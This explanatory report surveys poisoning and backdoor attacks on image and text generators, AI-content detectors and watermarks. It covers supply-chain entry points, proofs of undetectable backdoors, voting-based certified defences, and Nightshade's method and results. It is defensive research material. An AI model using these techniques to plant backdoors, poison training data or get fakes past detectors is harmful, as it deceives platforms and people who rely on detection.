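# Sabotage of AI generators, detectors and watermarks through poisoned data and tampered open-source code

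## How generators, detectors and watermarks are built, and where they can be tampered with

An AI generator is a program that produces pictures or text on request after training on a very large number of existing examples. Detectors and watermarks help people distinguish its output from human work. A detector is a classifier that estimates whether AI made a piece of content, without relying on a watermark. A watermark is a hidden signal that one tool embeds in generated content and a matching tool reads, usually with a secret key. Developers build generators, detectors and watermarking tools largely from other people's data and code, and some of those people could deliberately make them fail.

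The best-studied way to tamper with these systems is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model trained on them misbehaves. Code poisoning causes misbehavior by changing the software that trains or runs the model, without touching the data. Both attacks reach a system through its supply chain, meaning the datasets, libraries, pretrained models and add-ons from other people that go into it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

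### From a website to a training set

LAION and COYO, two of the largest public collections of captioned pictures, were built from web pages. If a dog breeder posts a photo captioned "Corgi", a crawler copies the page into a public web archive, and a dataset maker extracts the picture's address and caption. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) started from 2.9 billion such pairs, most of them from those two collections, and kept 103.8 million. It removed small pictures, unsafe pictures and those rated as ugly by an automatic scorer, merged near-duplicates, and blocked stock-photo sites. It also removed pictures with visible watermarks, which here means the stamps that photo agencies print across their samples, not the hidden signals defined above. About one in 45 of LAION's 2.1 billion English pairs remained.

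None of those filters is designed to detect poison. They select for large, attractive, safe pictures, so an attacker who supplies such pictures has much better odds than one in 45. The dataset's documentation gives the thresholds. Merging near-duplicates is more of an obstacle, because it reduces a thousand light edits of one picture to a single picture.

The breeder controls both the picture and the words beside it, and so does anyone who later takes over the site. Many public datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST points out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US research programme on hidden behaviour in models, also stresses that a large dataset can be spread across many servers with many owners, and that changing part of it requires no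 access to the model.

Site owners now have less control over the captions that generators learn from. Web captions are short and often wrong, so developers have other AI models write new ones. Aubin and colleagues used four captioning models, and *Lens* (2026) reports that training on detailed machine-written captions alone produced the best pictures. A site owner's own words can still reach the training data, though. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) keeps original captions that an automatic check rates as a good match for the picture, and picks at random between those and the machine-written ones. In *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), the captioning model reads the web text and adds whatever it judges informative, so a caption can say "Corgi Dog" where the model alone would have written "dog". This improves accuracy, but it also lets site owners influence the names the generator learns for things.

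Captioning training images by machine also makes a generator depend on the captioning model. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that was extended to image generators in January 2025, warns that an attacker who manipulates this model can poison captions in bulk. Training on pictures from other generators creates another dependency. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) combined 48 million images made by a single outside model with 326 million from the web. The 800 million pictures used to train *Lens* include a private collection of posters, slides and graphic designs, which an outsider cannot reach but an employee or contractor might.

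### How a diffusion model learns from the picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. In training, software mixes a picture with random noise, and a neural network learns to predict the difference between the two. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture step by step.

Running diffusion on every pixel is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved diffusion into a compressed space, and most later systems have done the same. The compression is done by an autoencoder, a trained network with two halves. The encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers called a latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into pixels. Diffusion operates only on the latents. In *FullFlow* (2026), a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which is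 196,608 colour values, becomes a latent of 16,384 numbers.

Compressing pictures into latents creates a place to tamper that is easy to overlook. *FullFlow* encoded its pictures once, saved the latents and trained from those files, and Aubin and colleagues ship ready-made latents with their dataset. Whoever prepares such files could alter a latent without changing the visible picture, so a person checking the pictures would find nothing wrong.

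Microsoft's Mage Team (2026), in *Mage-Flow*, set out the training rule of a current generator. Call the picture's latent *z*, the noise ε, and let *t* run from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture

z_t = (1 − t)·z + t·ε

together with *t* and a numerical encoding of the caption, and it must predict z − ε, the direction from the noise back to the picture. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, to shrink the squared error of that prediction, averaged over all the examples. Nothing in the rule tests whether a caption is true. If enough pictures captioned "corgi" show cats, the error falls when the network draws cats for "corgi". Data poisoning of generators rests on this.

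Mage-Flow also shows how much a new generator depends on outside models. A model from the Qwen family wrote the captions, and another, with its weights fixed, encodes the prompts. The team trained its own autoencoder to reproduce the latents of one from the FLUX family. Other outside models scored sample images for visual appeal, legible text and fidelity to the prompt, and these scores guided the last round of training. Alt and colleagues list such scoring models as a target too, because a corrupted scoring model can push the generator in a chosen direction even if the training set contains no poisoned images.

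### From a prompt to a published picture

A user now asks for a corgi on a beach. Many services first pass the request to a language model that adds detail. Alt and colleagues give the example of a tampered rewriter that adds a brand name to every prompt, so the brand appears in the pictures even though the generator is working correctly. The user may also have loaded an add-on, a small file of extra weights that teaches a trained generator a new style or character. Mage-Flow then takes 20 denoising steps, or four in its fast version, and the decoder produces the pixels.

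An embedding tool adds the watermark, either by slightly changing the finished picture or by steering how it is generated. The watermark is meant to be invisible, so users cannot tell by looking if a sabotaged tool leaves it out of some pictures. Someone who holds the secret key can also add the watermark to a genuine photograph, marking it as AI-made. The detection tool is vulnerable too, because it runs a statistical test for the watermark and a small change to the software can shift the result.

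The user posts the picture, and the platform runs a detector on it. The detector was trained on AI-made and human-made examples, and flaws in either set make it less reliable. Anyone who uploads generated pictures to a site treated as a source of real photographs adds them to the human-made set. Detectors also need fresh data because new generators keep appearing. NIST describes the risk of retraining in the older field of industrial attack detection. Detectors in industrial plants often retrain on data collected during operation, and an intruder can use the retraining to make later attacks look normal.

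A detector's accuracy is described by its true positive rate, the share of AI-made items it flags as AI-made, and its false positive rate, the share of human-made items it flags as AI-made. If 100 of 10,000 uploads are AI-made, a detector with rates of 90% and 1% flags 90 of them, along with 99 of the 9,900 human-made uploads. More than half of its flags are therefore false even without sabotage. A saboteur who wants people to stop trusting the detector does not have to change much, since raising the false positive rate to 3% would triple the number of false flags to 297.

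### The same path for a text

The text on the breeder's page is also used to train language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large body of text. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens of open data. Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly, and fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The Instella-MoE model was finally trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

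The later stages use far less data. *Instella* (2025), an earlier model of the same family, was fine-tuned to follow instructions on 2.3 million question-and-answer pairs from a handful of named public datasets. The same number of poisoned examples therefore makes up a larger share of the training data, known as the poison rate. A thousand poisoned pairs would be 0.04% of that fine-tuning set, while a thousand poisoned pictures would be less than one in a million of the 1.2 billion in Mage-Flow's first training stage. Whether a dataset's size protects against poisoning depends on whether the poison rate or the number of poisoned examples predicts an attack's success.

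The remaining steps for text resemble those for pictures, but text has less room to hide a signal. A text watermark usually uses a secret key to favor some plausible next words over others. A text detector learns from samples of human and machine writing, which can be tampered with in the same way as picture samples.

### Who can interfere, and what it takes

The people with access differ in what they already have and how much they need to find out. The table leaves out break-ins, which can give an outsider the same access as any of these people.

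| Who | What they control | What they need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of a scraped website | Pictures and words on their own pages | That a dataset draws on the site, and roughly what its filters keep |
| Contributor to a public dataset | The records they submit, sometimes with labels | The dataset's checks, and what its users train |
| Insider at a private dataset | Existing records, labels, perhaps the filters | What colleagues inspect |
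| Contributor to an open-source library | Code that many projects run | How the code affects training or output; not who the victims are |
| Supplier of pretrained models or add-ons | The weights themselves | What customers will test, and how they will retrain the model |
| Maker of a watermark tool | Embedding, detection and often the key | Almost nothing about the generator |

Researchers also classify attackers by how much they know. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and design, and black-box if the attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. Many experiments assume white-box knowledge to find the worst case. The breeder, who does not know which generator will use the photograph, is much closer to a black-box attacker.

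Code is hard to check because so many people contribute to it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, traced the direct and indirect dependencies of 48 widely used open-source AI projects and found 11,508 packages with some 392 million lines of code. No developer of a generator reads all of that, although somebody could. Trained weights are harder to check because, as Cesarano and Monperrus stress, looking at a file of weights, unlike reading a script, reveals nothing about the behaviour it will produce. Someone supplying tampered weights therefore has an advantage over someone supplying tampered code, even though the code reaches more systems.

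### Three kinds of failure

General degradation makes a model worse at everything. In the spam-filter attack of 2008, for example, attackers sent spam stuffed with words from ordinary mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. NIST notes that developers can usually see this damage in their standard performance figures.

A targeted failure affects one concept, prompt or kind of input while the model works normally on everything else. For example, a generator might produce a cat whenever someone asks for a corgi but draw everything else well. Tests of average quality will miss this unless they happen to include a request for a corgi, but ordinary users will eventually come across it.

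A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, pattern or signal. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) describes image generators that worked normally until the prompt contained one specific character or word, and then drew what the attacker had chosen. Because someone has to supply the trigger, the attacker needs influence both during training and at the moment of use, but can decide when the failure happens. A backdoor's quality depends equally on its attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the intended failure, and on how normal the model looks without the trigger. The line between backdoors and targeted failures is not sharp, and NIST classes some failures set off by a particular trigger word as targeted poisoning.

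### Poisoning and evasion, planted bugs and malware

Evasion is altering a finished image or text to fool an intact detector. For example, someone might crop a fake, blur it slightly or add a faint computed noise pattern until the detector passes it. The next fake will need the same treatment. Poisoning changes the detector itself, so later fakes may pass unaltered, whoever submits them. The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, which means training a model on examples altered to make it fail, so that it learns to resist them. According to NIST, it is among the few defences that have held up, though it takes extra computing and usually reduces accuracy on normal inputs. It also relies on intact training data and code, which a poisoner has already compromised.

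People also confuse two kinds of malicious AI software, planted bugs and malware. A planted bug changes what a model learns or produces. For example, a data-loading routine might attach wrong captions to some of the pictures. Malware in an AI package attacks the computer, stealing passwords or running the intruder's commands, and may leave the model unaffected. The safeguards against the two only partly overlap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, notes that SafeTensors, a file format for model weights, reduces the risk of attacks that run when a program opens the file, but does not address a model that behaves maliciously. An intruder who gets in through malware could go on to sabotage a model by editing its training data or weights, but a report of malware in an AI package is not by itself evidence that this happened.

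### Motives, and what the evidence can show

Some people, such as artists who object to unlicensed training, poison data in protest. A rival company might want a competitor's generator to produce embarrassing output. People who make fakes want them to pass as real, so their natural target is the detector or the watermark. Someone compromised by a genuine photograph may want nobody to trust detectors. The method seldom reveals the motive. For example, a detector that flags real photographs could be the result of sabotage or careless programming.

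Different kinds of evidence support different claims about this tampering. A theorem establishes what is possible or impossible under its assumptions, but not whether any real system meets them. A controlled experiment can show that a certain amount of tampering caused a certain failure, but the experimenters usually give themselves access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Machine learning results from before 2025 also need later confirmation, because newer models have replaced the ones studied.

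Examining systems in use reveals weaknesses, such as a lapsed domain in a dataset's list, but not whether anyone has exploited them. Accidental bugs show how long a fault can go unnoticed, but they are not evidence of malice. Reported cases of sabotage prove that someone tried, if the report is sound. They are a poor guide to how often sabotage happens, because successful sabotage may never be discovered and because the evidence of intent or damage is often one party's word.

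Tests of defences deserve the most suspicion, because a defence has not been seriously tested until it has faced attackers who know about it. NIST describes many published defences against evasion that worked against weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones. One team got past 13 of them by designing each attack for the specific defence.

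## Theory: how much tampering a model can withstand, and whether it can be found

The more examples a model needs to learn something, the smaller the share of poison that can spoil it. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if even the best learning method needs *n* clean examples to get a certain input right, any defence can tolerate at most on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. For example, if a detector needs 1,000 clean examples to recognise one kind of AI-made portrait and trains on a million examples, roughly 1,000 poisoned ones can defeat any defence. This figure is approximate because the conjecture leaves a constant factor unspecified. It also assumes a strong attacker, who knows the overall distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them.

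The reasoning compares two possible worlds that have different right answers for that portrait and whose data differ in a share δ of the examples. A learner needs at least about 1/δ clean examples to tell the worlds apart, because a smaller sample will probably contain none of the examples that differ. An attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing δ*N* examples on average. Where 1/δ clean examples are also enough to learn the answer, *n* is about 1/δ, so the attacker has to change about *N*/*n* examples.

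Wang and colleagues proved the rule for three simplified tasks: naming groups that are already sorted, memorising unrelated facts, and separating bell-shaped clouds of points. It remains a conjecture for real networks. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) adds that the rule may overestimate the power of attacks meant to make a model worse at everything, because poison that harms the model's result on one input may have no effect on another.

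### Why more clean data does not stop a backdoor

The conjecture puts an upper limit on how much poisoning the best possible defence can tolerate, but it does not give a dose below which ordinary training is safe. The difference matters a great deal for backdoors. Suppose poisoned pictures teach a detector that anything carrying a certain faint pattern is human-made. No clean picture contains the pattern, so a million more clean pictures would raise *N* without giving the model any evidence against the false lesson. The number *n* does not account for the trigger either, since it counts the clean examples needed to classify an input correctly, and clean examples never show what the trigger should mean.

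*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned training example is enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model or a standard kind of simple neural network. The attacker picks a random direction in the input space and places the poisoned example far out along it. When inputs have many dimensions, that direction is almost at right angles to all the clean examples, so they do little to stop the model from fitting the poisoned one. After training, moving any input far enough in the same direction flips the prediction. The attacker has to know the size of the training set, the range of the inputs and the training settings, but none of the data itself.

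However, in the worst case the example must lie further out as the training set grows, so it could be far larger than anything around it. Whether a filter would detect it is deliberately outside the proof's scope. Much smaller examples worked in tests on standard datasets. Peinemann and colleagues also review an earlier proof that a backdoor needs spare capacity, meaning that the model can memorise more than its proper task requires. For linear models with such capacity, the number of poisoned examples in that proof depends on the size of the model and the error the attacker will accept, not on the amount of clean data. *SilentCall* (2026) likewise found that, in fine-tuning a language model, whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

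### Certificates from a vote

For some systems, a developer can still get a guarantee by changing how the model trains. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes one such method.

1. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on the example's own content, and use it to sort the examples into *k* separate parts. For pictures, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
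2. Train one classifier on each part, with a fixed order of examples and fixed random numbers, so that the same part always produces the same classifier.
3. Show a new input to all *k* classifiers and return the answer with the most votes.

Because the parts do not overlap, inserting or deleting one example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. Let *c* be the winning answer and *n_c* its number of votes. The result cannot change as long as the number of inserted and deleted examples is no more than

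ρ = ⌊ ( *n_c* − max over *c′* ≠ *c* of ( *n_c′* + 1[*c′* < *c*] ) ) / 2 ⌋

where *c′* is any rival answer, the term 1[*c′* < *c*] adds one vote if the rival would win a tie, and the half brackets round down. With 1,000 parts and a vote of 620 to 380, the gap is 240. Each corrupted classifier can take a vote from the winner and give it to the rival, which closes the gap by two, so 120 changes produce at worst a tie. The guarantee is 120 if the winner takes ties and 119 if the rival does. An altered example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the same vote withstands about 60 alterations.

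The guarantee holds even if the attacker puts each poisoned example in a different part of the data and controls every classifier trained on those parts. If the dataset already contains up to 120 poisoned examples, the vote gives the same answer it would have given without them, though that answer may have been wrong. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided the trigger would not fool a model trained without the poison. It does not cover tampering with the code that sorts the examples or counts the votes.

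The method reduces accuracy because each classifier is trained on so little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test pictures were still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
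| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

These experiments are old, and a modern network would do better, but the trade-off follows from the method. Using more parts raises the largest possible guarantee, *k*/2, but leaves each classifier with less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain.

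The conjecture explains why better learning methods help. If each part holds the *n* examples that a good learner needs, there are *N*/*n* parts, and a winning margin of, say, 24% of the votes guarantees that the vote withstands 0.12 × *N*/*n* changes. That is the conjectured ceiling up to a constant factor, so the way to strengthen the guarantee is to use a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on automatically varied copies of the pictures. The vote then withstood twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and three times as many on a set of German traffic signs, at the same accuracy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) also strengthened the guarantee, by reusing each example in several classifiers.

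### Detectors can vote, generators mostly cannot

A detector gives one of two answers, so votes are easy to count, and it is small enough that training many copies is feasible. Some attackers control only labels, which its developer can also exploit. Levine and Feizi's variant for such attacks learns visual features from all the pictures without their labels, then splits only the labelled examples among the classifiers. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, it reached 89% accuracy, and its answers for half the test pictures withstood 392 changed labels. This method would suit a detector whose pictures come from a trusted source but whose "AI-made" and "human-made" labels come from outside contributors. It would not help against someone who uploads new pictures.

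Even for a detector, the protection is modest. A platform would have to run all 1,000 classifiers on every upload, and the guarantee would cover only 120 changes. In a training set of ten million, that is about 0.001% of the data, and one person with a script could upload more than 120 pictures.

Voting does not work for image generators, because two generators trained on different data will draw two different corgis, leaving no majority to choose. Each generator would also have to learn from only a thousandth of the data, and few developers could afford to train a thousand of them.

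Text generators are an intermediate case, since choosing the next token is a kind of classification. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains why the plain guarantee still fails. The guarantee covers one token, assuming the earlier ones stay the same, but an attacker who changes an early token can change everything after it. It is also too strict, because it rules out harmless changes, such as opening cleaning advice with "To" instead of "You", along with dangerous ones, such as advising readers to mix bleach with ammonia.

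Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify two properties separately: that no token changes, and that a specific harmful token or phrase does not appear. Suppose 100 models vote on an assistant's next action, and 60 choose "wait", 30 "ask" and 10 "pay", the harmful action. About 15 corrupted models could change the result from "wait" to "ask", but making "pay" win takes about 25. The guarantee against the harmful action therefore tolerates more corrupted models than the guarantee against any change. In their experiments, the method certified an agent's choice of tools against changes to as much as 0.5% of the dataset, and it cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many models for every token is slow, which Ghitu and Wicker call an open problem. The guarantee also covers only the data used after pretraining, so if all the models start from the same poisoned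 pretrained model, they can share its fault.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A certificate helps the people who train a model, but a platform that buys a finished detector can only inspect it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspection has limits. In their paper, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the inspector's access rather than the attacker's.

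The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in a feasible amount of time. A dishonest supplier builds this check into the classifier and treats each input as a message with room for a signature. On ordinary inputs the check fails and the classifier works normally. Someone with the secret key can make small changes to an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the check then succeeds and overrides the classifier's answer. A seller of fakes with the key could get any picture past a detector this way.

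The tampered model behaves differently from an untampered one only on inputs with a valid signature, so an inspector who found such an input would have forged a signature. The proof applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography already relies on them. Seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one. The supplier can also build the network so that further training leaves the backdoor in place.

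A white-box inspector has a better chance of finding the backdoor, because the signature check is in the weights and this construction does nothing to hide it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider the check easy to discover. Finding the check still does not reveal an input that triggers it.

For white-box inspection Goldwasser and colleagues had to turn to much simpler networks, with a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. In the main example the network computes

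h(x) = sign( Σ *w_i* · cos( 2π( ⟨*g_i*, x⟩ + *b_i* ) ) )

where the *g_i* are the random weights, the *b_i* are random shifts, and training sets only the *w_i*. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution with a regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input moves every cosine by about half a cycle. All the terms change sign, and so does the answer. Telling these numbers from honest ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, so no efficient inspector can do it, even with all the weights and the data.

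The attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random number generator. This report classes that as code poisoning, though an audit of the dataset and the training script would miss it. To prevent it, a customer can supply the random numbers, or generate them jointly with the supplier, and demand a cryptographic proof that the training ran as agreed. Such proofs take far more computation than the training itself, and they do not help a customer who relies on the supplier to design the model.

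This construction has two weaknesses. Subtracting an original input from its triggered version reveals the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also note that an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool such a network even better than the backdoor does. They built a stronger version for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input. Someone with the secret key can turn any input into a very different one that gets almost the same output, but nobody else can efficiently find such pairs. The tampered and honest models are so statistically similar that even someone with unlimited computing power could rarely tell them apart.

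The theory is less settled for ordinary image classifiers, which do not have a fixed random layer. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint pattern to the last layers of a trained classifier and cover it with random noise. They prove that, under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient inspector can distinguish the result from a clean model with the same noise added. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and three existing scanners did little better than guessing. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy model, not with the original. This is a real gap, because an inspector who knows what the weights should look like might notice the noise. Their own attack strengthens a direction that the network already uses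 to tell two classes apart, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

Results for generators are less practical. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a way to hide backdoors in language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing its behaviour, but they judge the method far too inefficient to use. Their proof also requires models without backdoors to contain scrambled programs. Another construction, which Eggen and colleagues summarise, builds cryptography into a language model's weights so that no efficient inspection can find the trigger, though inspection may still reveal that something is hidden there. None of these proofs covers diffusion models.

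### What a poisoner cannot hide

All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers. The dog breeder who poisons a web page controls neither, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this restricts which backdoors such an attacker can plant. Suppose an attacker can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples, such as the responses paired with prompts in a fine-tuning set. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule that separates triggered inputs from normal ones. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same procedure, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

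Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule depended on a single position in the list. After 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models told new triggered lists from normal ones with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Under that rule, both sides' accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

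The proof assumes that the defender already has a representative set of triggered inputs, which may be the hardest thing to obtain. It also does not cover attackers who use a secret key to compute special poisoned inputs. Still, an attacker who can only mislabel data cannot get the cryptographic protection available to one who supplies the model's weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

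*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that an undetectable backdoor need not be permanent, just as people can wash their hands without first looking for germs. The method comes from an older idea for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add two numbers, with wraparound as on a clock face, but get a random 15% of sums wrong. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The three answers are all correct more than half the time, so repeating this with fresh values of *u* and taking the majority result almost always gives the correct sum, even though the user never learns which sums the program gets wrong.

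The same trick works on a classifier or predictor whose backdoor affects only rare inputs. The defender queries the model at random points that look like ordinary inputs, where the backdoor probably has no effect, and uses those results to work out the answer for the suspicious input. Averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had considered in 2022, is less safe because an attacker who knows how large the alterations are can corrupt the answers for all inputs within that range.

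Reconstructing the correct answer for one input from a model's answers to others requires some known regularity in the correct answers. The 2024 proofs cover quantities that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and yes-or-no questions with a similarly simple structure, such as those that depend on only a few features. They assume only that the suspect model has good average accuracy, which the defender can measure. Cleaning the model is only worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than training a new one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a different defence, in which the defender must recognise a randomly chosen trigger when it appears. With realistic computing power, this defence is easier than learning the task from scratch for some kinds of model, but impossible for those rich enough to contain obfuscated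 programs.

This kind of cleaning works for addition because an exact rule connects one sum to another. Nobody has a comparable rule connecting the pixels of one picture to whether AI made a different one, so the method remains theoretical for detectors of AI-made images.

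## Experiments on poisoning image generators

Voting certificates do not work for image generators, so researchers measure how much poison a generator withstands by poisoning one and examining the images it produces. The best-known attack is Nightshade, a program that lets artists turn their pictures into poison. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) proposed it to discourage companies from training on artists' work without permission. Newer generators have replaced the ones they attacked, but researchers still compare new attacks with Nightshade.

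### Competing with one concept

In earlier attacks on classifiers, attackers had needed to control 5% to 20% of the training data. Generators learn from hundreds of millions of pictures, so poisoning even 1% would take millions of pictures. Shan and colleagues pointed out that someone who only wants to spoil a generator's pictures of dogs competes only with the training pictures of dogs. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, about 0.1% of the pictures are associated with "dog", and more than 92% of nouns are each associated with less than 0.04%. Even when related words such as "puppy" are counted, 92% of concepts are each associated with less than 0.2% of the pictures.

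These shares are small, but 0.04% of 600 million is 240,000 pictures. Shan and colleagues say a typical concept has thousands of training pictures. That fits the smallest model they attacked, which had an average of 2,260 per concept, but the larger models had an average of 986,000.

The researchers tested four generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures, which took eight days on a single processor. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, were already trained, and the researchers updated each with 100,000 more pictures, as companies often do.

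The first attack was plain mislabelling, which paired captions about dogs with pictures of cats. With 1,000 such pairs, more than 90% of the models' pictures for the attacked concept were wrong. A filter that scores how well a caption fits its picture caught 89% of the mislabelled pairs, but it also rejected 10% of clean ones.

### A dog to people, a cat to the model

Nightshade removes the mismatch. The picture beside a caption about dogs is a real photograph of a dog, altered so slightly that people still see a dog. The alteration changes the picture's features, the numbers that a generator's encoder computes from it, until they resemble those of a cat. If *x* is the photograph, *x_a* a picture of a cat and *F* the encoder, the program looks for the change δ that minimises

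D( F(x + δ), F(x_a) ), subject to ‖δ‖ < p

where *D* is the distance between two sets of features and *p* limits how different the picture may look to a person. A latent diffusion model trains on the encoder's output and never on the pixels, so it learns to connect "dog" with something close to a cat.

Each poisoned picture also influences the network more than a clean one does. Clean photographs of dogs vary in breed, pose, setting and caption, so the changes they cause in the network partly cancel out. Nightshade uses captions that are mainly about dogs and pushes every picture towards the same typical cat, so the changes add up. Shan and colleagues needed about 800 pictures for a successful attack when they made the poison with Glaze, an earlier tool that alters pictures to protect an artist's style.

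About 50 pictures poisoned with Nightshade made 70–80% of a model's attempts at the targeted concept fail, and 100 made SDXL fail 85% of the time. An attempt fails if an automatic classifier assigns the picture to another concept, and clean models fail less than 8% of the time by this measure. Fifty pictures in an update of 100,000 is a poison rate of 0.05%. Some of the pictures that passed were deformed, such as a dog with six legs, and at this dose people rated only 20% of those that passed as usable.

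The attacker does not need a copy of the target model. When Shan and colleagues used one of the four models to make 200 poisoned pictures and attacked another with them, 72–90% of the second model's output was wrong.

### Spread to related concepts

Poisoning "dog" also spoils "puppy" and "husky", so users cannot avoid the damage by rewording the prompt. Shan and colleagues measured how far apart concepts are in SDXL's numerical encoding of prompts. With 100 poisoned pictures, the model failed 76% of the time on the concepts nearest the poisoned one, 22% on fairly distant ones and 5% on unrelated ones, which is no worse than a clean model. The damage also spread through looser associations. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures in the style of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, even when the prompt did not mention fantasy, but did not spoil pictures in Van Gogh's style.

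Attacking 250 concepts at once made SDXL's pictures worse overall. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality, rose from 15.0 to 39.6. FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and a lower score means a closer match. Random noise scores 49.4. Shan and colleagues suggest that many attackers could wreck a model this way without coordinating. But the experiment mixed 25,000 poisoned pictures with 100,000 clean ones, a poison rate of 20%, so it is weak evidence about what scattered artists could do to a dataset of billions.

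### The defences that failed, and one that worked

Shan and colleagues assumed that the defender had their method and still found no good defence. Poison causes large training errors, but so do many unusual clean pictures. A filter on training error caught 47% of the poison and wrongly rejected 10% of the clean data. That left 159 of the 300 poisoned pictures, which was more than enough for the attack to work. The filter for mismatched captions also caught only 47%, because it uses different features from the generator's, and the alteration hardly affects them. Watching for concepts that suddenly become more common did not help either, because the poison seldom changed a concept's count by more than 30%, and about a fifth of concepts varied by more than that between two random samples of clean data.

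The Nightshade researchers also replaced every caption with one written by BLIP, an older captioning model. This lowered the attack's success rate by less than six percentage points, because BLIP still recognised the dog in a poisoned image and wrote "dog". Today's developers use stronger captioning models, which protect well against mislabelling but may not help against Nightshade, because the attack needs accurate captions.

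Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, found a much better defence by exploiting the fact that anyone can run the protection tools. Running Nightshade on clean pictures produces matched pairs that differ only in the poison, and these pairs can teach another network what the poison looks like. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe the design:

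1. An autoencoder takes in a picture, suppresses its content and outputs an estimate of the alteration alone.
2. The program computes the entropy of this estimate, a measure of how varied its values are. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the picture as protected.
3. It subtracts the estimate from the flagged picture to recover something close to the original.

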